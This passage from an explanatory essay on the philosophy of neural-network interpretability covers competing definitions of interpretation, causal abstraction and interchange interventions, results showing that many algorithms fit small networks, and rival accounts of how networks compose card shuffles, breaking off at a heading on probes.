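If explanations of networks are already available, interpretation must add something else. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that someone finds easier to understand. They classify interpretations in three ways.

An interpretation is total if it changes every part of the explanation: the fact explained, the premises and the reasoning that connects them. For example, an engineer who has explained that input 1 counts towards output 1 might learn what the inputs and outputs stand for, and explain instead that pointed ears count towards "cat". This comes closest to what logicians call interpretation, because it assigns things to symbols. A partial interpretation keeps some parts. "The output is 'cat' because three times the ear score is 2.7 and four times the snout score is only 0.8" explains the same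 output from a simpler premise. Another kind of partial interpretation keeps both the premises and the fact explained but looks for a shorter deduction, as a mathematician might with a proof that needs a computer to check its steps.

An interpretation is local or global only in comparison with another. One explanation is local relative to another if it covers only some of what the other explains. Newton's law of gravitation applies to any two bodies, so a version restricted to the Earth's attraction is local relative to it. Similarly, the rule "the output is 'cat' if the ear score is above about 0.27", which is correct for animals with a snout score of 0.2, is local relative to the rule for all animals.

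Finally, an interpretation may be approximative or isomorphic. An approximative interpretation replaces the model with something simpler that gives similar outputs. For example, the rule "the output is 'cat' if the ear score is higher than the snout score" agrees with our network on 87.5% of possible animals, if every combination of scores is equally common. The rule fails for an animal with an ear score of 0.6 and a snout score of 0.5, which the network labels "dog". An isomorphic interpretation presents the same thing in a more familiar form, as a translation may help a reader who doesn't know the original language. Erasmus and colleagues use "isomorphic" more loosely than logicians do, since they are willing to apply it to a different kind of model that only reproduces a network's outputs to any desired accuracy.

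Researchers often use decision trees for this purpose. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, usually about one input at a time. A tree that asks only whether the snout score is below 0.375 agrees with our network on about 81% of possible animals. More questions would improve the match, but the boundary between "cat" and "dog" depends on both scores at once, so a tree that asks about one score at a time can only approximate it in small steps. Trees that closely match useful networks tend to be so large that they are not much easier to understand than the networks.

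### A local approximation worked out

Many popular methods for explaining single outputs, including LIME and SHAP, combine localising with approximating. They fit a simple model to the network's behaviour in a small neighbourhood around one input.

Suppose a network has learned to square numbers, and a user wants to know how its output depends on the input near *x* = 3. At *x* = 3, the output is 9 and rises six times as fast as the input. The straight line with the same value and slope there is 9 + 6(*x* − 3), or 6*x* − 9.

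| Input | Network's output, *x*² | Approximation, 6*x* − 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.6 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 51 | 49 |

The difference is always (*x* − 3)², so the line is close near 3 but off by 49 at 10. A user who can tolerate an error of 0.25 can rely on it between 2.5 and 3.5, and one who can tolerate an error of 1 can rely on it between 2 and 4. A user who is told only that "the network computes 6*x* − 9" has been told something false, because the formula is exact only at *x* = 3.

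Local interpretations can be exact, though. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the absolute value of its input, which is the number without any minus sign. For positive inputs, the simpler rule "the output equals the input" is exactly right.

### Whether interpreters start from an explanation

Beisbart and Räz object that this definition departs from how people use the words. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model already were. People who try to interpret a model want to understand the model and its behaviour, and they usually have no existing explanation to improve.

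Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the weights provide the initial explanation, even if nobody has written it out. But this answer doesn't work when a company keeps its weights secret. An outsider can still find the rule about ears and snouts by trying out inputs, and so interpret the network's behaviour without an explanation to start from. Erasmus and colleagues' definition therefore describes one common way of interpreting a model, but not every way.

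Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing and to define both in terms of understanding. They suggest that the relevant kind may be objectual understanding, which means understanding a subject as a whole, such as the French Revolution. Explaining one output is only part of understanding the toy network in this way. A person who understood it could say what it does with a new animal, how it reaches the output and what would change the result.

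Their definition leads to a dilemma, because a true account of a large network is too complicated to grasp and a simple one is partly false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a completely correct explanation would duplicate the model. This is too strong as a general claim about behaviour, since the rule about ears and snouts is shorter than the network and matches every output, though nobody expects to find such a rule for a language model.

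One solution is to require that explanations be true but accept that simplified models can give people some understanding. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig points out that researchers can use a simplification without believing it. A person who uses 6*x* − 9 to approximate the network near 3, and knows how fast the error grows, has no false beliefs about the network. Beisbart and Räz concede that philosophers who think understanding is simply knowing a correct explanation cannot adopt this solution.

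### Krishnan's objection

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. As Beisbart and Räz summarise her argument, people want interpretable models because they want to justify decisions, detect discrimination or combine a model's output with their own judgement. She thinks we should pursue these goals directly, since we can describe all of them without mentioning interpretability.

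The bank imagined earlier screens loans with the toy network's weights and scores for income and debt. A regulator who suspects that it refuses women more often than equally creditworthy men can compare the two groups' results without knowing what happens inside the network. Krishnan's argument is convincing in this case.

It is weaker for an individual applicant. The bank refuses someone with an income score of 0.6 and a debt score of 0.5 because three times 0.6 is less than four times 0.5. The arithmetic explains the refusal but doesn't justify it, since the bank would also have to defend giving more weight to debt than to income. But no one could judge that defence without knowing that the model weighs debt more heavily. Beisbart and Räz make the same point about the legal right to an explanation, which they think is mainly a right to learn the reasons that justify a decision.

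They offer two other replies to Krishnan. Interpretability may be valuable for its own sake, as scientific understanding often is. It may also resemble money, which people want because it serves many purposes, including some they can't yet foresee. The second reply is stronger, because a bank that understands its model is better prepared for complaints nobody has thought of. However, it doesn't show that interpretability is always the most efficient way to achieve a particular goal.

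### Räz's pluralism

Räz accepts that there are many kinds of interpretability and tries to order them by classifying explanations according to what they explain and what they use to explain it. One can explain a single output by the model's weights, or the overall pattern of outputs by how developers trained the model. An outsider can use only inputs and outputs to explain the pattern. No explanation of a single output would answer more general questions, such as why networks with a huge number of adjustable weights often do well on new examples instead of just memorising the old ones.

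This classification clarifies the common claim that people affected by a model's decisions don't care about its inner workings. The refused applicant may not want the weights explained, but the best explanation of why she was refused may still use them.

The form of her question matters too. If she asks what would have changed the result, the bank can tell her that an income score above about 0.67 would have been enough, but this answer takes the bank's model for granted. Räz warns that such questions can exclude what most needs explaining, which here might be the bank's reason for choosing this model.

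Even the simplest models are interpretable for different reasons. Räz compared linear models with decision trees. In a linear model, adding 0.1 to an input changes the output by the same amount whatever the input values, so what one learns from one case applies to all the others. In a tree that splits cases by snout length, one can't infer the answer for long snouts from the answer for short ones, and has to understand how the questions divide up the cases. Both kinds of model become harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows. Räz found no mathematical property that explains why people find both easy to understand, apart from the trivial case of a model that always gives the same output.

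Räz argues that once someone has asked a definite question, facts about the model determine whether an answer is correct. He therefore rejects the idea that pluralism makes interpretability a matter of taste, with whatever satisfies a listener counting as an interpretation. He compares interpreting models to proving theorems, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can still check each proof.

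On this view, interpreting and explaining overlap but are not the same. The calculation with neurons A and B explains an output without assigning any content to A. Someone who labels A a "cat detector" has assigned it a content but hasn't explained any output. The statement "Pointed ears and a short snout make the network output 'cat'" both assigns content and explains an output.

### Oh's defence of post-hoc explanation

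Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) gave critics of post-hoc methods another argument besides Rudin's. They proved that widely used methods for ranking the importance of inputs can fail to do better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc methods are imperfect but argues that scientists can still learn from them.

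The defence depends on the difference between understanding a model and using it to understand a natural phenomenon. Oh uses "mediated understanding" to mean that scientists come to understand the phenomenon by combining the model's behaviour with explanation methods, their own expertise and empirical tests. "Bounded factivity" is Oh's term for accepting simplifications as long as researchers state the limits of those simplifications.

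Oh's main example is work by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Explanation methods suggested that the best network relied on nerve structures and two less studied kinds of hormone-producing cell, and relied less on beta cells, which make insulin and are the main focus of diabetes research. The methods also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that in patients the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells, even after adjusting for age, sex and body mass.

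This is good evidence that post-hoc methods can suggest useful hypotheses. It is much weaker evidence that they describe models correctly, because the measurements would support the finding about fat cells even if the method had misrepresented the network. Oh would probably accept this, since the defence is mostly about learning from models rather than learning about them. The defence also covers only models that scientists build to make predictions, which leaves out chatbots.

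Oh also argues that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts one should also accept a simplified explanation of a complex model. But an interpretable model has only one set of errors, whereas an explanation of a complex model adds its own errors to the model's. The bounds within which an explanation holds are also hard to find. We could work out exactly where 6*x* − 9 fails because we knew that the network was squaring its input. Researchers usually need approximations because they lack that kind of knowledge, and Oh admits that bounded factivity doesn't yet have measurable criteria.

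### Explanations inside the network

Chalmers takes interpretability to mean explaining AI systems in terms that people can understand, so an interpretation depends partly on its audience. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold an "Explanatory View" that a trained network already contains implicit explanations of its behaviour, which researchers have to extract.

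They argue that a network can do well on new data only by picking up regularities in its training data, and that these regularities leave structure inside it. They call the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its ur-explanation. An interpretation is then more than a convincing story, because it can match or fail to match the ur-explanation.

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The rule that compares three times the ear score with four times the snout score is behaviourally faithful to the toy network. But for the first animal, the rule's only intermediate value is 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9, while the network's activations are 1.6 and 0. The rule therefore has little explanatory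 faithfulness, although it may be all a user needs.

A description of the two neurons' sums would match every activation, but only because it repeats what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this result by also requiring a good explanation to compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. Their definition has another difficulty. Doubling all four weights changes the activations but not the outputs, and most people would say the same explanation still applies. The definition therefore needs rules for translating between the steps of an explanation and the activations. Theories of causal abstraction try to supply these rules.

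Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements:

- The explanation concerns the network itself, and not a larger system such as a chatbot that also uses search tools.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions.
- It traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- Some possible observation could show it to be false.

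By these requirements, reading the reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer is not mechanistic interpretability, even if what the reader learns is true and useful.

It is odd to say that a network contains an explanation. Thunderclouds contain the causes of thunder, but a meteorologist still has to explain it. Some philosophers use "explanation" for the causes themselves, but Erasmus and colleagues rejected this usage for machine learning because every network would then be explained automatically, and people who demand explanations want something they can read. One can keep most of the Explanatory View by saying instead that a network contains a mechanism, which makes some explanations of the network true and others false.

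Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation also depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. An engineer who has to guarantee a model's safety needs more detail than one who wants to adjust its tone. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people only ever interpret a neural network at some scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. Similarly, whether 6*x* − 9 was a good account of the squaring network depended on how much error a user could tolerate. The contrast with Chalmers is therefore smaller than it first appears, since people determine which of the explanations that are true of the network are useful.

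### Whether people can understand what networks learn

A model may have no explanation that is both true and understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to succeed on new data, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They consider mechanistic interpretability intractable without it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi can point to cases where researchers have found genuine algorithms in networks. Their argument about structure also gives some support, because anything with structure has a description shorter than a full list of its details. But a short description may still be too long to understand. If a network has a billion weights, a description a thousand times shorter still contains a million numbers. A shorter description also isn't always easier to understand, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a compressed computer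 file, which is smaller than the original but no clearer. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts, in which case there may be little to understand beyond the full list of details.

The conjecture is more plausible if people can learn new concepts. A reader who follows the arithmetic understands what activates neuron A, even without a word for it. Physicists learned to think about curved spacetime in a similar way. Ayonrinde has proposed methods for teaching people the concepts that machines use. But if people can learn new concepts, the principle is harder to test, because a researcher who fails to understand a network can always suppose that she hasn't yet learned the right ones.

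The principle may also be stronger than the research requires. If people could understand only a tenth of what a language model has learned, mechanistic interpretability could not explain the whole model, but it could still explain how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Partial understanding would be a bigger problem for an engineer who needs to rule out dangerous behaviour, because that behaviour could come from the part nobody understands.

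## When is a network correctly interpreted as running a particular algorithm?

Researchers often explain a network by naming an algorithm it runs, for example one that finds the subject of a sentence and then picks a verb to match. Such a claim goes beyond describing the network's outputs, because different algorithms can give the same outputs. It also goes beyond describing the network's arithmetic, which contains no subjects or verbs. Philosophers of mind had disagreed about claims of this kind for decades when asking what it would take for a brain to compute something.

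### How a rock could add

An early answer was that a physical system runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states so that they occur in the order the program specifies. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is far too easy to meet, and John Searle argued much the same in 1992.

Suppose a program adds 1, 2 and 3 by passing through three states: it stores 1, 2 and 3, then 3 and 3, and finally 6. A rock in the sun warms from 15.0 degrees to 15.1 and then to 15.2. If we match these temperatures, in order, with the program's states, the rock has added three numbers. We could also match them with the states of a chess program. Nothing about the rock limits how we match its temperatures with states, just as nothing in the formal language prevented us from exchanging Paris and Rome.

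David Chalmers replied that the matching must also hold for states that did not occur. If the program had started with 4, 5 and 9, its next states would have been 9 and 9, then 18. A rock that runs the program must therefore have other states that would follow one another in the same way. But a rock that warms steadily could pass this test too, if we match 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2 degrees with the three new states.

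According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), Chalmers therefore also required that each component of the program's state correspond to a part of the system, and that the parts affect one another as the components do. The rock fails this requirement because its temperature is a single quantity, so no part of the rock stores the 4 and could change while the 5 and the 9 stayed the same.

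This reply works for rocks, but neural networks have many parts that affect one another and respond to inputs, so we still need to say which parts, or combinations of parts, we may match with the steps of an algorithm.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, state them roughly as follows:

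- **Computational theory:** what the system is supposed to do, as a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An adding machine turns three numbers into their sum.
- **Representation and algorithm:** how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and by what steps it gets from one to the other. The machine might use decimal digits and add the first two numbers before the third.
- **Implementation:** how a physical device or a piece of software carries out those steps, for example with cogs or transistors.

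Two machines can agree at the first level and differ at the second, so correct sums do not show how a machine adds.

Earlier writers had applied Marr's levels to training, where the algorithm is the method that adjusts the weights. Davies and Khakzar wanted to apply the levels to the finished network. They point out that this is trivial without interpretation, because one can only call the activations the representation and the whole calculation the algorithm. For the cat-and-dog network, that would mean restating the sums for neurons A and B. They distinguish semantic interpretation, the search for what activations represent, from algorithmic interpretation, the search for the operations performed on those representations.

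An algorithm can be described in more or less detail, so an interpreter can correctly identify the family a network's algorithm belongs to but be wrong about which member of the family it is. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a family of methods for training networks. Adam, a method in this family, specifies more of the procedure, and anyone who runs Adam has to specify still more, such as the size of the steps.

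### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction makes precise the idea that a network's parts affect one another as an algorithm's steps do. Geiger and colleagues describe both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value, usually from the values of other variables. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule, for example by fixing the variable at a chosen value.

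An algorithm *H* is a causal abstraction of a network *L* if two mappings exist. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention *i* that ω covers, they must satisfy:

τ(the result of running *L* after *i*) = the result of running *H* after ω(*i*)

In other words, a researcher will get the same answer whether she changes the network, runs it and translates the result, or translates the change first and runs the algorithm with it.

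The most common test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value it has for another input, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement. Suppose a network adds three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and might first compute either *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*. The researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) and inserts the internal value from (4, 5, 9). The output should be 12 if that value is *a* + *b*, and 15 if it is *b* + *c*.

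| | First computes *a* + *b* | First computes *b* + *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Internal value for (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 5 |
| Normal output for (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Internal value for (4, 5, 9) | 9 | 14 |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) after the insertion | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

Both algorithms give 6 without the insertion, so only the intervention distinguishes them. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the prediction, which they call the interchange intervention accuracy.

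The researcher also needs a hypothesis about where the network stores the value. In one possible network, the first neuron computes *a* + *b*, the second copies *c*, and the output is their sum. If she inserts 9 into the first neuron when *c* is 3, the output is 12, as the first algorithm predicts. The second algorithm requires the value *b* + *c*, which this network doesn't store. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activations, 3 and 3, but *b* + *c* is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second, so it can't be determined from the activations.

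In a network with three neurons that copy *a*, *b* and *c*, and an output that adds them all at once, no single neuron stores a sum of two numbers. But we can describe the three activations by the sum of the first two, the first minus the second, and the third. For (1, 2, 3) these are 3, −1 and 3. If we replace the sum with 9 and convert back, the activations become 4, 5 and 3 and the output is 12, so the first algorithm passes.

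We can equally well describe the activations by the first number, the sum of the other two, and their difference, which gives 1, 5 and −1. Replacing 5 with 14 and converting back gives 1, 6.5 and 7.5, and the output is 15, so the second algorithm passes too. The two results don't contradict each other, because each intervention changed different neurons. They would conflict only if both algorithms involved the same internal value. Still, it seems odd to say that this network adds two of the numbers first, let alone that it does so in two different orders.

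### Why researchers allow translations

Geiger and colleagues call such a change of description a translation. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. A stricter rule that allowed only individual neurons, or groups of them, would avoid the odd result, but it would exclude algorithms that trained networks seem to use.

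The main example is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the relation within the first pair, sameness or difference, also holds within the second. The correct answer is "yes" if the first pair is two circles and the second is two stars, or if the first is a circle and a square and the second is a star and a moon. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, while pigeons and some other primates have not. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

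Neural networks can learn this task and apply it to new objects. When Geiger and another group of co-authors examined such a network, they could not match the algorithm's two intermediate results with separate sets of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations in one layer. A rotation is a linear translation, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, like the sums and differences in the adding network. Much research on language models also assumes that linear translations are enough.

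### What happens when every mapping is allowed

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a translation to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as long as four further conditions hold:

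- One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended, as with all finite texts.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The second and third conditions matter most. If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can pair them with the values the algorithm would have stored for that input. After an intervention, it can pair the changed values with activations that lead to the output the algorithm would produce. Like Ned Block's conversation machine, such a mapping produces every correct answer from a table. This fails for the first adding network, which has the same activations for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). But Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks rarely lose information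 in this way.

They then tested whether a computer could find such mappings in practice. In one experiment, they trained small three-layer networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer on the task with two pairs, where each object was a list of four numbers. They compared mappings that used individual neurons, linear mappings, and non-linear mappings that used a second, reversible neural network. They trained the linear and non-linear mappings to make interventions on the network match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, then measured accuracy on fresh examples.

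With linear mappings, the obvious algorithm fitted much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made the comparison. With non-linear mappings, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible mapping also reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. One rival algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single later step, stayed near 50% under all mappings. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping network was too small for this algorithm, so a mapping that must exist in theory can be hard to find.

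The second experiment used language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear mappings aligned this algorithm with 100% accuracy to models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also aligned it to the two smallest trained models, which had not learned the task.

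The mapping had probably learned to distinguish givers from receivers, since it would be absurd to conclude that a random network does so. But its accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data, so it had not learned a general method.

Linear mappings gave more believable results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect fit only towards the end of training, roughly as the model's own ability improved. Sutter and colleagues are therefore inclined to trust them, but admit they cannot formally justify this preference. They also found that these mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may learn part of the task.

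### Counting the interpretations of a small network

A second group found many interpretations without using complicated mappings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a computer could check nearly every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logical operations can produce this result in several ways, including these two:

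| Inputs | "Either" | "Both" | "Either" but not "both" | Only the first | Only the second | One or other of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth and seventh columns match, but the algorithms compute them using different intermediate results. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for "exclusive or" that a network of this depth could implement.

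They first followed the strategy of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still gave the right output for every input. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can have more than one reading. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. An interpreter who counts any activation above 0.25 as "true" will say that the neuron computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 0.75 will say that it computes AND. The activations fit both readings equally well, although other parts of the circuit may rule one out.

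The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms in this way and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This is stronger evidence than the 45,543 circuit readings, because those only had to fit the activations that normally occur, while the mappings also had to predict the effects of interventions.

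The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because less of the network was idle, but the reduction levelled off after four operations.

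The researchers could not search large networks completely. When they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain a valid circuit.

The disagreement is probably smaller than the totals suggest, because they count circuits separately even when they differ by one superfluous connection or are copies of one algorithm in different places. Few people would call these rival theories. The networks are also tiny, and a language model trained to do thousands of tasks may allow fewer alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. Even in their small network, two different algorithms passed the same strict test.

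### Whether an interpretation has to be unique

One response is to accept several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists can describe the same motions with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If an engineer only wants to predict or control a network, any interpretation that lets her do so may be good enough.

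In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

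This is sensible advice about levels of detail, but it doesn't cover every case. A description of a cell and a description of its molecules can both be true because they answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the level of detail the same, so if one interpreter says a neuron computes "either" and another says it computes "both", appealing to different levels won't reconcile them.

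Another response is to look for stricter criteria. An obvious one is to prefer the simplest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They are more hopeful about requiring that an interpretation account for all the network's states, and that researchers show by experiment that the parts left out make no difference.

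Geiger, who helped develop the methods that Sutter and colleagues tested, responds to the theorem differently with Harding and Icard. They accept it and hold that a network does implement every algorithm that some translation reveals, because a researcher can use the translation to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit for the task with two pairs that works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It also records whether the first two objects are the same, but never uses that information. A translation can turn the circuit into the obvious algorithm, which compares the results for the two pairs. But to simulate a change in the first result, a researcher must rewrite the rule the circuit uses to compute its final answer. Most people would say that the circuit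 doesn't really use the obvious algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about good explanation, not implementation.

For them, a good explanation usually has to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. A child who uses the obvious algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces should also solve it with up and down arrows, once she can tell the arrows apart. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which linear mappings helped to predict how language models would respond to altered versions of a task. In one version, the researchers changed the currency when the model had to decide whether a price lay between two amounts.

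This answer explains what was wrong with the mappings that failed on unfamiliar names, but it doesn't always select one algorithm. Computing *a* + *b* first and computing *b* + *c* first give the same sum for all numbers, so outputs alone can't distinguish them on any new input. A researcher would have to check whether the same internal location continues to pass interchange tests on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how a network will change with further training, and two algorithms with the same outputs might differ in those predictions.

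Predicting new cases can also justify an interpretation that fits the network slightly less well. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it gives 20 for (7, 7, 7). The algorithm "add the numbers, but answer 20 for three sevens" matches the network perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that plain addition may still explain more, since it is more likely to predict other cases. An interpreter who wants to know why the network fails on three sevens needs a different explanation.

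### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Researchers have published conflicting accounts of which algorithm one kind of network runs. The network is given two shuffles of five cards and learns to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as performing one after the other. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. Mathematicians call these shuffles a group, because combining any two gives one of the 120, and every shuffle has one that undoes it.

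Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks solve this problem by multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. One can assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, which is unrelated to the sense of an internal state that stands for something.

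Addition on a twelve-hour clock is a simple case. Each hour corresponds to a rotation by 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, one rotates by 270 degrees and then by 150, which makes 420, or 60 after a full turn. The algorithm then scores each possible answer *c* by 2 cos(60° − *c* × 30°). The score is 2 for two o'clock, about 1.73 for one or three o'clock, and −2 for eight o'clock, so the algorithm answers "two". For shuffles it does the same with larger matrices:

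1. It looks up the matrices of the two shuffles.
2. It multiplies them.
3. For each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the product. This total, the trace, is largest for the correct answer.

Chughtai and colleagues supported their account with evidence from a network with 128 hidden neurons. Traces from two matrix assignments accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 output scores. The same two assignments accounted for nearly all of the weights that encode the input shuffles. By changing coordinates, the researchers could recover the combined shuffle's two matrices from the hidden activations almost exactly. When they removed the component of the activations corresponding to the larger matrix, the network's loss, a measure of its errors, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the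 components for the two separate shuffles made no difference.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each input shuffle gave most neurons one of only a few values, depending on which of several sets, called cosets, the shuffle belonged to. One such coset is the set of all shuffles that move the first card to the second place.

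One type of neuron tests whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5 after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves this card to some place, and the second shuffle moves a card from some place to place 5. The card from place 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when these two places are the same. To compare them, the neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 through 5, then subtracts the value of the second place from that of the first. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second takes its card from place 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, which means no. If the second also takes its card from place 2, the result is 0, which means yes.

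Neurons of this kind replace negative numbers with zero, so a result of −4 would also become 0 and look like a yes. The network compensates with other neurons, including some that subtract in the opposite order. The answers for all 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place identify the combined shuffle. On this account, the network compares places rather than multiplying matrices.

Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. The larger of the two matrix assignments uses four-by-four matrices, whose trace is always one less than the number of cards a proposed answer puts in the right place.

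| Proposed answer | Cards in the right place | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| The correct shuffle | 5 | 4 |
| The correct shuffle with two cards exchanged | 3 | 2 |
| A shuffle that puts every card in a wrong place | 0 | −1 |

A network that counts matching places will therefore rank the answers exactly as one that computes traces does. Stander and colleagues proved a more general connection, which explains why the output scores had seemed to confirm the matrix account. Recovering the matrices from the activations is also less decisive than it seems, because the 25 yes-or-no answers, written in a square as 1s and 0s, form a matrix that represents the combined shuffle. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how the network arrives at this information.

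Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions on 128 networks trained on five cards. Reversing the sign of the values from one of the two shuffles should stop them from cancelling out, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also replaced the operation that turns negative numbers into zero with one that removes the minus sign. A result of −4 then becomes 4 instead of 0, so it no longer looks like a yes. Although no network had been trained with this operation, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell.

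This last result is the best evidence for their account because the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. They also report finding no sign of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, apart from a very simple assignment that only distinguishes two types of shuffle.

These experiments only partly settle the dispute, since they covered shuffles of five and six cards. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups, including addition on a clock with 113 hours. Cosets cannot help there, because they come from smaller groups inside the larger one. Since 113 is prime, the clock's only smaller group is the trivial one that leaves every hour unchanged. Networks may therefore use something like rotations for the clock and comparisons for the cards. Chughtai and colleagues had also found that networks with the same design and training data could learn different matrix assignments from different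 random starting weights, so a correct account of one network may not apply to another.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats clocks and shuffles as cases of one task. It gives its network separate weights for the two inputs because the order of two shuffles can matter. Spectral patterns in the weights are part of both earlier accounts, so a proof that training produces them would not by itself show whether a network multiplies matrices or compares places.

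## Do a network's internal states have meanings, beliefs or goals to be found?

Stander and colleagues could say that a neuron compares two places in a row of cards because they already knew that the network's inputs stood for shuffles. Researchers who study a language model would like to discover what its internal states stand for by examining those states. They might ask whether a pattern of activations stands for Paris or for the claim that Paris is in France. If it stands for the claim, they may also ask whether the model believes the claim, wants it to be true or is only considering it.

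### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

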